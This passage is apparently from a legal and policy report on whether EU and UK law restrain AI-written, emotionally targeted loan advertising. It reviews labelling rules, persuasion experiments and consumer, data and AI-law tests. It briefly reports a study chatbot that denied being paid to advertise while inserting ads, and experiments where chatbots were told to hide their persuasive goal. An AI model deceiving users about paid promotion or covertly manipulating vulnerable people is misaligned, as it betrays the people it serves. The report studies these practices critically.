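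The AI Act requires companies to inform people when they use an emotion recognition system, but this requirement doesn't cover message B. The Act defines these systems as ones that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, which excludes software that infers shame from a search history.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), one prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough to tell users that a chatbot is an AI. Reminders are likely to be necessary when users may be in emotional distress or want financial advice, and a line in the terms and conditions is never enough. Article 50 doesn't require a lender to disclose that it has instructed its chatbot to sell loans.

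### Whether AI-written copy needs a visible label

Article 50 requires a machine-readable mark on ordinary AI-written advertising copy, but not a visible label. The Act requires a visible label on AI-written text only when a company publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission says this duty doesn't cover the text of advertisements and product descriptions unless it makes claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. An advert saying that a diet pill lowers blood pressure might therefore need a label. Message B doesn't need one, because it promises only that borrowers will be able to look people in the eye.

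Even the diet advert could go without a label if someone with relevant knowledge had checked its substance and a person or company took editorial responsibility for it. A company that writes a separate message for each customer might also avoid the labelling duty, which applies only to published text and not to private correspondence. The guidelines don't cover personalised adverts, so a court might disagree, and it would be odd to exempt the most closely tailored messages.

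The company that provides the AI system is responsible for the machine-readable mark. For systems on the market before 2 August 2026, the obligation applies only from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The lender could take on this duty by retraining a bought-in system on its own click records and running it under its own name. The AI Act does not require a platform that only carries the advert to preserve the mark, although the Commission encourages it to.

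The rules for pictures and video are stricter. A realistic AI-generated person counts as a deepfake even if nobody like them exists, so a video of a synthetic influencer trying out a product needs a visible label. A picture of a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape needs no label as long as it doesn't mislead people about the car. A similar New York law, in force since June 2026, requires anyone who produces an advertisement and knows that it contains an AI-generated performer to disclose this conspicuously. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. If message B included an AI-generated actor weeping with relief, both laws would require the lender to disclose the actor, but neither would require a visible label on the text.

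### When people know that AI wrote the message

A visible label on the text might not have made much difference. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans each read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and showed the rest no label.

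On average, the messages moved people's support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the participants told that AI was the author, 94.6% believed it, but this group's views shifted almost exactly as much as those of people who saw no label. The estimated difference was 0.11 points, and the margin of error allows for the label reducing the effect by at most about 1.7 points. Older people may be an exception, since they responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

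Other studies have found that labels do put people off. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of the research, cites an experiment in which participants judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they carried an AI label. The survey also reports that disclosure made little difference when the messages suited the reader's personality. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message don't necessarily match its effect on their views, so readers may rate a labelled argument lower and still be persuaded by it.

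Labels also do little when people already know what the labels disclose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults chat with an AI that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Some saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat, and 97.8% of them remembered it afterwards. The views of people who saw the label moved by 13.1 points, compared with 12.6 for people who saw no label. But at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to a chatbot, and 29.5% of those without a label wrongly remembered seeing one.

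Even when a label tells readers something they didn't know, it may not affect why the message works. Gallegos and colleagues' messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, whose quality doesn't depend on who wrote them up. Message B relies on shame about a debt, and readers want relief from that shame just as much after learning that software wrote the message. Neither experiment tested this kind of appeal, so people might resent it more if they knew it came from a machine.

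### Warnings about purpose and targeting

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a third group a label that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal. These participants' views moved by 6.3 points, about half as much as the others'. They argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

Some of that effect may have come from the order to conceal, which makes any campaign look bad. A company could remove that order from its instructions to make the label less damaging. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr couldn't separate the effects of the label's parts, and they warn that the label's overall effect may fade as people get used to it.

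A similar warning had much less effect in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. When a chatbot merely listed the sponsored books first, 26.8% of participants chose one. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote those books, 61.2% did. In another group, participants learned beforehand that the chatbot would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label, but 55.5% still chose one.

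The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. At face value, the warning removed about a sixth of the increase that the chatbot's persuasion had produced, or roughly a third at most given the margin of error. People may have been less guarded about a free book than about a political campaign, or the warning may have been too mild because it didn't quote the instructions.

Many participants also seem to have seen the label without taking it into account. At the end of the experiment, they could swap their book for a dollar. After the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in each group that had faced a persuasive chatbot, even the group that had seen the labels throughout.

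Warnings about targeting have had disappointing results too. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies that compared political ads tailored to personality with untailored ones, with and without a pop-up warning. The tailored ads kept a persuasive advantage despite the warning.

Brief training can help people recognise such ads. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2021), participants filled in a short questionnaire about the personality trait that the advertiser was targeting. In two experiments with 828 people, this improved their accuracy at spotting ads aimed at them by up to 26 percentage points. Reading a description of the trait didn't help, so people seem to need to think about their own personality.

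But Zaire, the targeting expert in Klenk's example, recognised every baby advert and still began to doubt her decision. The training would also be awkward to adapt to emotional vulnerabilities, because a platform that asked its users how ashamed they were of their debts would be collecting the data that the lender wants.

### Unnoticed adverts in chatbot answers

A label can't help people who don't notice it. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked products into its answers. The 179 participants were told that they were assessing the chatbot's personality. One group used an ordinary chatbot, another got answers containing unlabelled adverts, and a third got the same kind of adverts with a small "Sponsored" link below each answer. Clicking the link opened an explanation of the advert, along with the profile the software had built of the user.

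About half of the people who had the link didn't notice it, and at most four of roughly 60 clicked on it. Participants who used GPT-4o, the more capable of two models, rated its answers as more credible and helpful with unlabelled adverts than with none. Some mistook the product links for references. People trusted the chatbot less when the adverts were labelled.

Each combination of model and label had only about 30 participants. The adverts also appeared inside the answer, whereas ChatGPT's appear below it, so the results are most relevant to companies considering putting adverts inside answers.

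Participants were more willing to question the chatbot than to click on a link. About 18 asked it about the adverts, and many wanted it to leave the adverts out. One asked whether anyone was paying it to advertise and reported that it said no. A rule on chatbot adverts should therefore cover the chatbot's answers to such questions as well as the label. An auditor can easily test those answers by asking the chatbot the same questions.

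### The case for disclosure and the burden on the reader

A label can be worth requiring even if it doesn't weaken the message, because people are entitled to know who is trying to influence them and on what grounds. Some will switch off personalisation or choose another lender. The few participants who gave up their sponsored book for a dollar presumably cared that someone had steered them, although most of those who still had theirs were content to keep it.

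Disclosure also gives auditors something to check. If a platform tells users that it chose them for their age, but its records show that it used their late-night searches, a regulator has a false statement in writing. The regulator can punish that without proving that anyone took out a bad loan, which is much harder to prove. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

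A duty to disclose may also change what companies are willing to do. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who saw the campaign's instructions supported stronger penalties against the campaign. If the lender had to print "We chose you because you seem ashamed of your debts", its marketing staff would probably choose a different approach.

The main objection to labels is that they leave the job of recognising marketing to the people least able to do it. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, advise chatbot users to look for faint disclosure text, consider whether a brand is well known enough to come up on its own and watch for odd changes of tone. This is sensible advice for someone comparing running shoes, but someone lying awake worrying about debt has less attention to spare and a stronger wish to believe the offer. Changes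 of tone will also become harder to spot as models improve.

Companies can also exploit labels. A lender that tests its messages could test its labels too and keep the one that loses the fewest clicks, so regulators would need to set the wording and position of labels. The lender might also argue that customers can't complain because it warned them. The European Commission rejects this reasoning for Article 50, since complying with the labelling rules doesn't make a use of AI lawful. Disclosure is useful to regulators, but it protects distressed readers poorly and can't replace limits on the message itself.

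### A label for message B

The most informative label for message B would cover all the relevant disclosures and add the price:

> **Advertisement from [name of lender].** We used AI to write this for people who feel embarrassed about debt. You are seeing it because your late-night searches suggested that you might. This loan costs 39% APR: borrow £1,000 for a year and you repay about £1,190. If your current debt charges less, this loan will cost you more. **[Stop using my searches for ads]**

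The label improves the answer to the reviewer's fourth question, because it helps the person notice what is going on and resist it. The lender also concedes the first two questions by admitting that it inferred a vulnerability and wrote the message to fit. The answer to the third stays the same, because the label doesn't make the loan any cheaper.

The experiments roughly suggest how many people the label might put off. In the lender's test, 4% of people in distress clicked on message B and 1% clicked on message A, so among 10,000 people in distress, B would get 300 more clicks than A. If the label halved B's advantage, as the full disclosure did in the British experiment, 150 of those extra clicks would remain. If it removed only a sixth, as in the book experiment, 250 would remain. Neither experiment involved debt or shame, and neither label stated a price. Stating the price might discourage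 more people than everything else on the label.

With this label, the lender would also be telling recipients, and anyone who glanced at their screen, that its software had flagged them as people who might be ashamed of a debt. At the error rates in the earlier example, about 70% of recipients would not be ashamed of any debt. Moving the explanation behind a link would keep it more private, but very few people would open it. The lender could avoid this problem by showing message A to adults in general, because the label would then need only the lender's name and the word "advertisement".

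## European Union law on manipulative and targeted marketing

The lender can still send message B if it carries a label. Four European Union laws already in force could go further than labelling. The AI Act bans some manipulative and exploitative uses of AI, and the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers almost anything a business does to sell to consumers. The Digital Services Act (DSA) limits the data that platforms may use to target ads, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how any organisation may use personal data. A fifth law, the Digital Fairness Act, is still a proposal. This section again assumes that the lender advertises in Ireland.

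### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, both to companies that supply AI systems and to companies that use them. To show a breach, a regulator has to establish four things:

1. The system uses a subliminal technique, which works below a person's awareness, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
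3. People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result is significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to be.

Message B could be manipulative even though it isn't subliminal, since anyone can read every word of it. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines give the example of a system that uses someone's personal data to write highly persuasive messages, or exploits their individual weaknesses, to the point of causing significant harm. The guidelines also cover systems that have learned manipulative techniques from training data or human feedback without anyone intending it, so the lender couldn't defend itself by showing that its software had arrived at the appeal to shame through testing. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

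The Commission doesn't regard personalised advertising as manipulative in itself. The AI Act's preamble also protects "common and legitimate commercial practices", including advertising, but only if they comply with other laws, such as consumer and data protection law. It therefore makes sense for a regulator to check those laws first.

The lender's test helps only a little with the second and third points. People in distress clicked on message B four times as often as on message A, but clicks don't show how many of them took out a loan. The regulator would need to know how many people borrowed only because they had seen the message, which a lift test could estimate.

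Significant harm is probably the hardest point to prove. Financial and psychological harm both count, and the Commission looks at how severe, widespread and lasting the harm is and how vulnerable the affected people are. Suppose a borrower takes £1,000 from the lender at 39% to pay off a credit card that charges 25%. Over a year they repay about £1,190 instead of £1,126. The loan leaves them £64 worse off, which few courts would call significant harm.

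Arrears are more serious. In the invented lift test, message B put about 100 extra people in 10,000 into arrears, and a regulator could argue that this is significant harm. The lender would answer that a message that puts one person in 100 into arrears isn't "reasonably likely" to harm anyone. The Act doesn't set a figure that would settle the dispute.

### Grief, loneliness and the listed vulnerabilities

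Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to a person's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation". Like the ban on manipulative techniques, this one requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. A regulator doesn't have to identify a manipulative technique, but must show that the vulnerability is due to one of the three listed grounds.

Grief and loneliness don't usually count as a "social or economic situation", which the Commission reads as a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group. It accepts that temporary circumstances such as unemployment or over-indebtedness may count, but excludes "grievances or loneliness" because anyone may experience them. "Grievances" presumably means grief. Exploiting grief or loneliness could still breach the ban on manipulation, and a system that exploits a lonely person's old age or someone's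 long-term depression could still fall under the grounds of age or disability.

This makes the ban a poor fit for emotional vulnerability. Message B is a borderline case because shame about a debt isn't a listed ground, but over-indebtedness may be. The Commission gives the example of an algorithm that targets adverts for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in a dire financial situation. A regulator should therefore find out how many of message B's recipients were over-indebted, which is easier to document than shame.

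Fines for breaching either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No authority appears to have published a decision applying either ban to an advertisement, perhaps partly because authorities could not impose these fines until August 2025.

### The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies whether or not a business uses AI. The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the directive as a "general safety net". A practice is unfair if it falls short of the care that people can reasonably expect of a business and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's decisions. The directive does not require proof of significant harm.

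The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive generally judges marketing by its effect on the average consumer, who is assumed to be reasonably well informed and observant. Someone worrying about debt in the middle of the night may not fit that description. But when a business directs a practice at a particular group, the test is how it would affect the average member of that group. If a lender targets people who seem ashamed of their debts, its message is therefore judged by its effect on the average person in that group.

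The Court of Justice also held in 2024 that constraints such as cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. The case concerned Compass Banca, an Italian lender that offered people loans and unrelated insurance at the same time. The court added that offering the two products together was not automatically unfair.

A separate clause protects people who are particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", if the business could reasonably have foreseen the effect on them. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance, this list is not exhaustive, and someone may be vulnerable in one situation but not in another.

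The directive's rules on aggressive practices probably offer the best case against message B's appeal to shame. A court deciding whether a business used undue influence considers whether it exploited a misfortune or circumstance that it knew about and that was serious enough to impair the person's judgement. The 2021 guidance gives examples of targeting that could qualify. In one, a business uses its knowledge of a teenager's vulnerable mood to time emotional adverts. In another, a lender tries to exploit someone's situation by making them offers when it knows another lender has barred them for failing to pay.

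Whether the lender was "aware" depends on its records. If the instructions to its LLM mention people embarrassed by debt, as they do in the invented case, the lender knew which weakness it was appealing to. It could still argue that it didn't know any particular recipient was ashamed, or that embarrassment isn't serious enough to impair judgement.

The missing interest rate may also breach the directive, which bans misleading omissions. Showing the rate on the next page, before borrowers sign, might not protect the lender. The Court of Justice held in 2013 that even deciding to enter a shop can count as a decision about a purchase, and clicking on an advert is much like entering a shop.

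Message B is easier to assess under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, a more specific law that member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. The directive requires credit adverts to carry a clear and prominent warning that borrowing money costs money, and Message B has no such warning.

Regulators have used unfair-practices law against marketing that pressures a vulnerable group. In 2024, the Dutch consumer authority fined the games company Epic about €1.1 million over the shop in its game Fortnite. The authority objected to adverts telling children to "Get it now" and to misleading countdown timers. Epic disputed the findings. The children were considered vulnerable because of their age, which is much easier to establish than an emotional state.

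### Sensitive data and minors under the Digital Services Act

The DSA bans two kinds of targeted advertising on online platforms, even if the user consents. Article 26(3) bans ads based on profiling that uses special category data, such as data on health, religion or sexual orientation. Article 28(2), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, bans ads based on profiling with a user's personal data when the platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor.

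Both rules bind online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces. They don't cover the lender's own emails or website. The DSA treats search engines as a separate category, so the rules don't cover an ad beside a search result either. They may also not cover an ad in ChatGPT, if the law treats ChatGPT only as a search engine.

Message B doesn't breach these rules, because debt isn't special category data and the recipients are adults. A version aimed at people with depression would be different. The rule on sensitive data has already led LinkedIn to change its practice. In June 2024, after a complaint from civil society groups and questions from the Commission, it stopped letting advertisers target European users by their membership of LinkedIn groups, which can reveal details such as religion or health.

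### Consent under the GDPR

The GDPR applies to everyone who handled data for message B, including the lender, the platform and any broker. In practice, advertisers need a person's explicit consent to use special category data. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that the rules on this data apply even if the information is wrong or the company didn't mean to collect it. If a company's software wrongly labels someone as depressed, the label is therefore still health data.

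A company still needs a legal basis to use ordinary personal data, such as a search about missed payments. In the same case, the court found that Meta could hardly justify personalised advertising as necessary for its contract with users, and that without users' consent, its commercial interest did not outweigh their rights. Consent must be freely given, specific and informed. Clicking "accept personalised ads" once probably does not count as consent for software to infer from someone's late-night searches that they feel ashamed.

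The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they affect someone significantly. European data protection authorities said in 2018 that targeted adverts usually don't have such an effect, but they gave an exception that fits the lender's case. Someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees adverts for high-interest loans may sign up and get further into debt.

Regulators have imposed large fines under the GDPR for targeted advertising. In October 2024, the Irish Data Protection Commission fined LinkedIn €310 million because it had no valid legal basis for analysing users' behaviour and targeting ads at them. That decision concerned permission to use the data, so a regulator could reach a similar one about message B without showing that it exploited anyone. Valid consent would therefore remove much of the case under the GDPR, even if the message was cruel.

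### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and move its substance into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, explains that the Commission wants to enforce some of the rules itself and can do so only if they apply directly. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to agree on a text.

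A new chapter on "digital fairness" would add more specific rules. Breaching any of them would itself be an unfair practice, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry. A regulator would not need to show separately that the practice distorted anyone's decisions. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

**Article 12**, on personalised advertising, would forbid businesses from targeting ads using profiling based on special category data, or targeting anyone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. It would in effect extend the DSA's two limits to businesses that aren't online platforms. Busch and colleagues had recommended extending the limit on minors, with the same "reasonable certainty" condition.

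Article 12 would not stop message B. *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* (Meineck, 2026) points out that advertisers could still sort people by whether they are poor, shop "like crazy" or think of themselves as losers. The last group is close to the one the lender had in mind.

**Article 13** would ban personalised prices based on profiling when they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the business knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. The lender offers everyone 39%, so the ban would not apply. It might apply if the lender charged 49% to people whom its software flagged as ashamed.

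Even then, the "reasonable certainty" condition could protect the lender. In the earlier example, only about 30% of the people flagged were ashamed of their debts, and the lender could argue that 30% isn't reasonable certainty. Under the proposal, businesses wouldn't have to process more data to find out who is vulnerable. That is good for privacy, but it leaves a business with crude software in a safer legal position than one with accurate software.

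**Article 10** would forbid any business from running an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their decisions. The DSA has a similar rule, but only for platforms. It isn't clear that the wording of an advert counts as part of an interface. The lender's application page certainly would, and its chatbot probably would too.

The proposal also lists ten manipulative designs that would always be illegal. They include fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). A sales chatbot that kept pressing a borrower who had said "I'll think about it" might well qualify. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the digital rights network EDRi, welcomes the list because regulators have struggled to prove unfairness case by case.

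Article 5(3) changes the test of who is vulnerable. It drops "infirmity" and covers people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, credulity, or a misfortune or other circumstance serious enough to "impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this as recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from belonging to a category. Under the heading "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough", Domínguez de Olazábal argues that financial pressure, exhaustion, distress or loneliness may change how someone responds to commercial pressure.

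Both reactions are reasonable, because the new wording covers more kinds of vulnerability than the current list but requires the vulnerability to be serious. A recent bereavement should qualify, while loneliness or embarrassment about a modest debt may not. The 2021 guidance already interprets the current list broadly, so requiring a serious vulnerability might even leave people in milder distress with less protection than they have now.

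Two further changes in the proposal would affect AI systems that sell. The proposal confirms that continuing to use a service counts as a consumer decision, so regulators could more easily apply unfair-practices law to a companion chatbot that pressures people not to leave. It would also require an AI agent that can make contracts for its user to disclose any payment for proposing a contract and to ask the user to confirm it. This requirement excludes financial services, so it wouldn't cover commission that a shopping agent earned on loans.

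When the Commission itself handles an infringement that affects several countries, it could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The maximum fine available to national authorities would have to be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. If the lender had a worldwide turnover of €1 billion, including €200 million in those countries, the Commission could fine it up to €60 million, and national law would have to allow fines of up to €8 million or more.

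### The ban that is missing from Article 12

The Commission seems to have considered a wider ban. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities more generally, but Article 12 contains no such ban.

Meineck's separate reading of the article supports the second part of this report. The blog is the only direct source for the first part, but its account fits what the Commission has said elsewhere. According to the proposal's explanatory memorandum, the proposal stems from a mandate to tackle online profiling, "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes". Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) reports that an earlier review of consumer law named targeting that exploits people's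 vulnerabilities as a key problem. The European Commission's public summary, *Digital Fairness Act Proposal*, still lists "unfair personalisation targeting their vulnerabilities" among the problems the law addresses.

The Commission could find only partial support for that summary in Articles 5(3) and 13, because Article 13 deals only with prices and Article 5(3) is a test for judging whether a practice is unfair. A regulator who objected to message B would have to argue the case on its facts, much as under the present directive.

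### The argument over a wider ban

The European consumer federation BEUC supports the proposal. In BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), its director general, Agustín Reyna, said that legislators must introduce "clear redlines" when websites exploit consumers' vulnerabilities. He spoke the day before the proposal was published, so his support doesn't amount to approval of Article 12.

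Others wanted the law to intervene earlier. In its position paper *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat, 2026), EDRi calls for "structural fairness" to be the law's core principle and for a presumption that addictive design is unfair when it uses emotional profiling. In *Digital Fairness Act*, the academics Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) propose treating the exploitation of "digital vulnerability" as a failure of professional diligence, which is half of the existing test for unfairness. Under their approach, a regulator would not need to identify a vulnerable group before objecting to a system that searches for weak points.

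Meineck would ban all tracking and profiling for advertising and let advertisers match ads to the page or app around them. His colleague Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance*, also complains that the proposal leaves people unprotected against tracking and the trade in their data. If profiling were banned, the platform could no longer choose message B's readers by their searches. The lender could still place the same words beside an article on how to tell your partner about a debt, where many readers would also be ashamed, but it would learn less about each reader and have less to test.

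Industry groups doubt that a wider law is necessary. In its *Digital Fairness Act Consultation response* (2025), FEDMA, a European marketing association, asks the Commission to assess existing laws first, because the DSA's advertising rules have applied to all platforms only since February 2024. In its *Digital Fairness Act Position paper* (2025), Alliance Digitale calls digital vulnerability an "untested" concept that would be hard to enforce and asks for rules aimed only at clearly harmful practices. Both groups represent companies that earn money from targeting, but a law does need terms that compliance officers can apply.

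The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank partly funded by companies, objects on privacy grounds. Its paper *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox: Redundant Rules, Real Privacy Costs* (2026) came out six months before the proposal. The concern is legitimate, because a company with a duty to protect grieving customers might feel obliged to find out who is grieving, and would then hold a list of them, which nobody should want.

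However, a ban on exploiting vulnerabilities needn't create that duty. It could forbid businesses to use information about vulnerabilities that they have inferred or bought, which would give them a reason to stop inferring it. The objection that a ban would be redundant is even weaker for emotional states. The rules on sensitive data don't cover shame or ordinary grief, the AI Act's list of vulnerabilities doesn't include loneliness, and unfair-practices law covers these states only if a regulator can successfully argue that it does.

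A wider ban would still need careful wording, because a ban on every advert targeted at an emotional vulnerability would stop a bereavement counsellor from advertising to the bereaved. To allow the counsellor's adverts but not the lender's, the ban would have to depend on whether the offer works against the person's interest, which is the third of the reviewer's four questions. That would make it harder to apply than Article 12, which depends only on what data the advertiser used.

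### Message B under each rule

The table covers a case in which message B reaches adults in Ireland, the platform selected them by their late-night searches and every applicant gets the same 39% rate.

| Rule | Message B | Fact that decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a): manipulation | Uncertain | Whether the message impaired people's judgement and led to significant harm, such as arrears |
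| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b): listed vulnerabilities | Uncertain | Whether it exploited people's over-indebtedness, and how badly it harmed them |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive: aggressive practices | Uncertain | What the lender knew about recipients, and how serious their situation was |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive: misleading omissions | Uncertain | Whether leaving out the rate affected the decision to click or borrow |
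| Consumer Credit Directive: warning | Caught | The advert doesn't warn that borrowing costs money |
| DSA, Article 26(3): sensitive data | Not caught | The profiling used searches about debt and nothing about health |
| DSA, Article 28(2): minors | Not caught | The recipients are adults |
| GDPR: legal basis | Uncertain | What people agreed to when they accepted personalised ads |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act, Article 12: targeting | Not caught | No special category data and no minors |
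| Proposed Digital Fairness Act, Article 13: prices | Not caught | Everyone gets the same rate |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act, Article 10: interfaces | Uncertain | Whether an advert's wording counts as part of an interface |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act, Article 5(3): vulnerability test | Uncertain | Whether shame about debt is grave enough to impair judgement |

The only clear breach is the missing warning, which the lender could fix by adding one sentence while keeping the appeal to shame. Where the result is uncertain, it depends mostly on records that the lender and the platform hold. A regulator that needs to act quickly should probably start with the GDPR, because the company must be able to show that people consented, whereas the regulator must prove that a practice was unfair.

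The answers would change if the lender had aimed at a different weakness. If the platform's software had selected people because their searches suggested depression, the platform would have breached Article 26(3) of the DSA, the GDPR would have required explicit consent, and Article 12 of the new law would ban the lender's targeting. If it had selected people because they had recently lost a husband or wife, none of those three rules on sensitive data would normally apply, and the regulator would again have to argue that there was undue influence.

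## British and American law on manipulative and targeted marketing

If the lender ran its campaign in Britain, message B would be subject to laws derived from EU law. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but British courts now decide how to interpret it, and Parliament rewrote the rules on unfair marketing in 2024. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and its constitution protects advertising as speech.

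### Sensitive prompts in Britain

The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* concludes that LLMs and AI agents create no new data protection requirements for online advertising. The UK GDPR still governs any use of personal data, including a chatbot prompt that a company can link to a person. The Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations (PECR) still generally require consent before a company sends someone marketing emails, or stores or reads information on their device, for example through advertising cookies.

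A prompt can reveal something sensitive without stating it. Kemp Little's *£200bn Adtech industry in the ICO's spotlight* reports that in 2019 the ICO considered explicit consent necessary for using health and other special category data in ad auctions, even if a company had only inferred the data. According to PPC Land's *ICO publishes guidance on profiling tools for online safety compliance*, the ICO takes a similar approach to profiling for online safety, applying the stricter rules to sensitive information that a system generates as well as information it receives. Under the ICO's general guidance, whether an inference counts as special category data depends on how certain it is and whether the company draws it deliberately.

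Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he can't face his bills and that his antidepressants have stopped working. An advertising system that puts him in a "low mood" group is using health data and needs his explicit consent. If he asks only how to tell his wife about a credit card, data about his shame is ordinary personal data. The system still needs a legal basis for using it, and the ICO expects him to be able to understand how his prompt affected the ads he sees. But software might infer depression before assigning a harmless label such as "interested in loans", so an auditor should ask for the intermediate labels as well as the final one.

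The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept PECR's consent requirement for advertising cookies and raised the maximum fine for breaking PECR 35-fold, according to Rijo (2026), in *Data (Use and Access) Act*. In April 2026, the ICO (2026) advised the government to let publishers store and read some information for advertising without consent, but to keep the requirement for tracking and profiling. The lender would therefore still need consent for its targeting. Britain's leading case on consent concerns a man who gave it while his gambling was out of control.

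### The gambler and Sky Betting

A man who describes himself as a recovering gambling addict sued the company behind Sky Betting and Gaming over its marketing from 2017 to early 2019. The courts call him RTM to protect his identity. The Guardian reported that he had lost £46,000 and had received at least 1,389 marketing emails in 2017 and 2018, about two a day. The emails offered free bets and prizes, and he often deposited money as a direct result.

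The records RTM requested from the company, together with what emerged later in the litigation, filled more than 2,400 spreadsheets. According to Computer Weekly's *High Court*, the company held around 500 pieces of behavioural data on each customer at any one time and updated them continuously. Its models identified RTM as a "high-value" customer. The company also had a system to stop marketing to people at risk, but it set the financial triggers so high that someone of his modest means could never reach them, even when he was spending all the money he could get. Its witnesses accepted that some of the customers most attractive to its marketing team might also be those most at risk.

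The lender could make the same mistake with a guardrail metric. A rule that stops marketing to anyone with £5,000 in arrears would not protect people who can borrow only £1,000.

The company said that RTM had agreed to all this. The Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026) sets out what he did:

1. In April 2017, he clicked "accept and close" on a banner about cookies.
2. On 26 July 2017, the company recorded that he had opted in to marketing, and the marketing began two days later. He couldn't remember opting in.
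3. On 6 April 2018, he scrolled through new terms and a privacy notice, ticked boxes to confirm that he had read and accepted them, and kept his existing marketing preferences. He said he hadn't read the privacy notice, and that any ticking he did would have been to get it off his screen.

In January 2025, the High Court ruled in his favour. Mrs Justice Collins Rice asked whether RTM had understood and wanted what he was agreeing to, whether he had freely chosen not to find out, and whether the company could prove either. She found that his consent fell short because his gambling problem had impaired his choices. UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) reports that she thought he might have been so preoccupied with his compulsion that he did the minimum needed to get on with gambling. She accepted that the 2018 process would be good enough for most customers, but held that the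 company bore the risk of the few for whom it wasn't.

### Whether a vulnerable person's consent counts

On 21 April 2026, the Court of Appeal overturned that ruling on all five grounds. It held that the test of consent is objective. A company must show that the person did something to signal agreement, such as ticking a box, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A court judges this from what the company told the person, what the person did and the general relationship between the company and its customers. It doesn't consider the person's state of mind or whether a vulnerability impaired their choice.

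Lord Justice Warby, who gave the lead judgment, reasoned that under the High Court's test no company could be sure it was obeying the law. However good the company's consent forms were, a customer might have an addiction it didn't know about or be ticking the box at gunpoint. He also noted that RTM had legal capacity and had wanted the marketing, and that the law generally holds adults to unwise decisions. The court found that RTM had opted in and that the company had built his profile mainly from his betting. It found no evidence that the company had used cookies for the emails he complained about.

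The ICO joined the appeal and agreed that the test should be objective, but it argued that consent might fail if a company knew, or ought to have known, about the customer's vulnerability. Even Sky Betting accepted this argument, but the court rejected it because judges would have to examine both sides' states of mind, and companies would have to prove that they hadn't known about the vulnerability.

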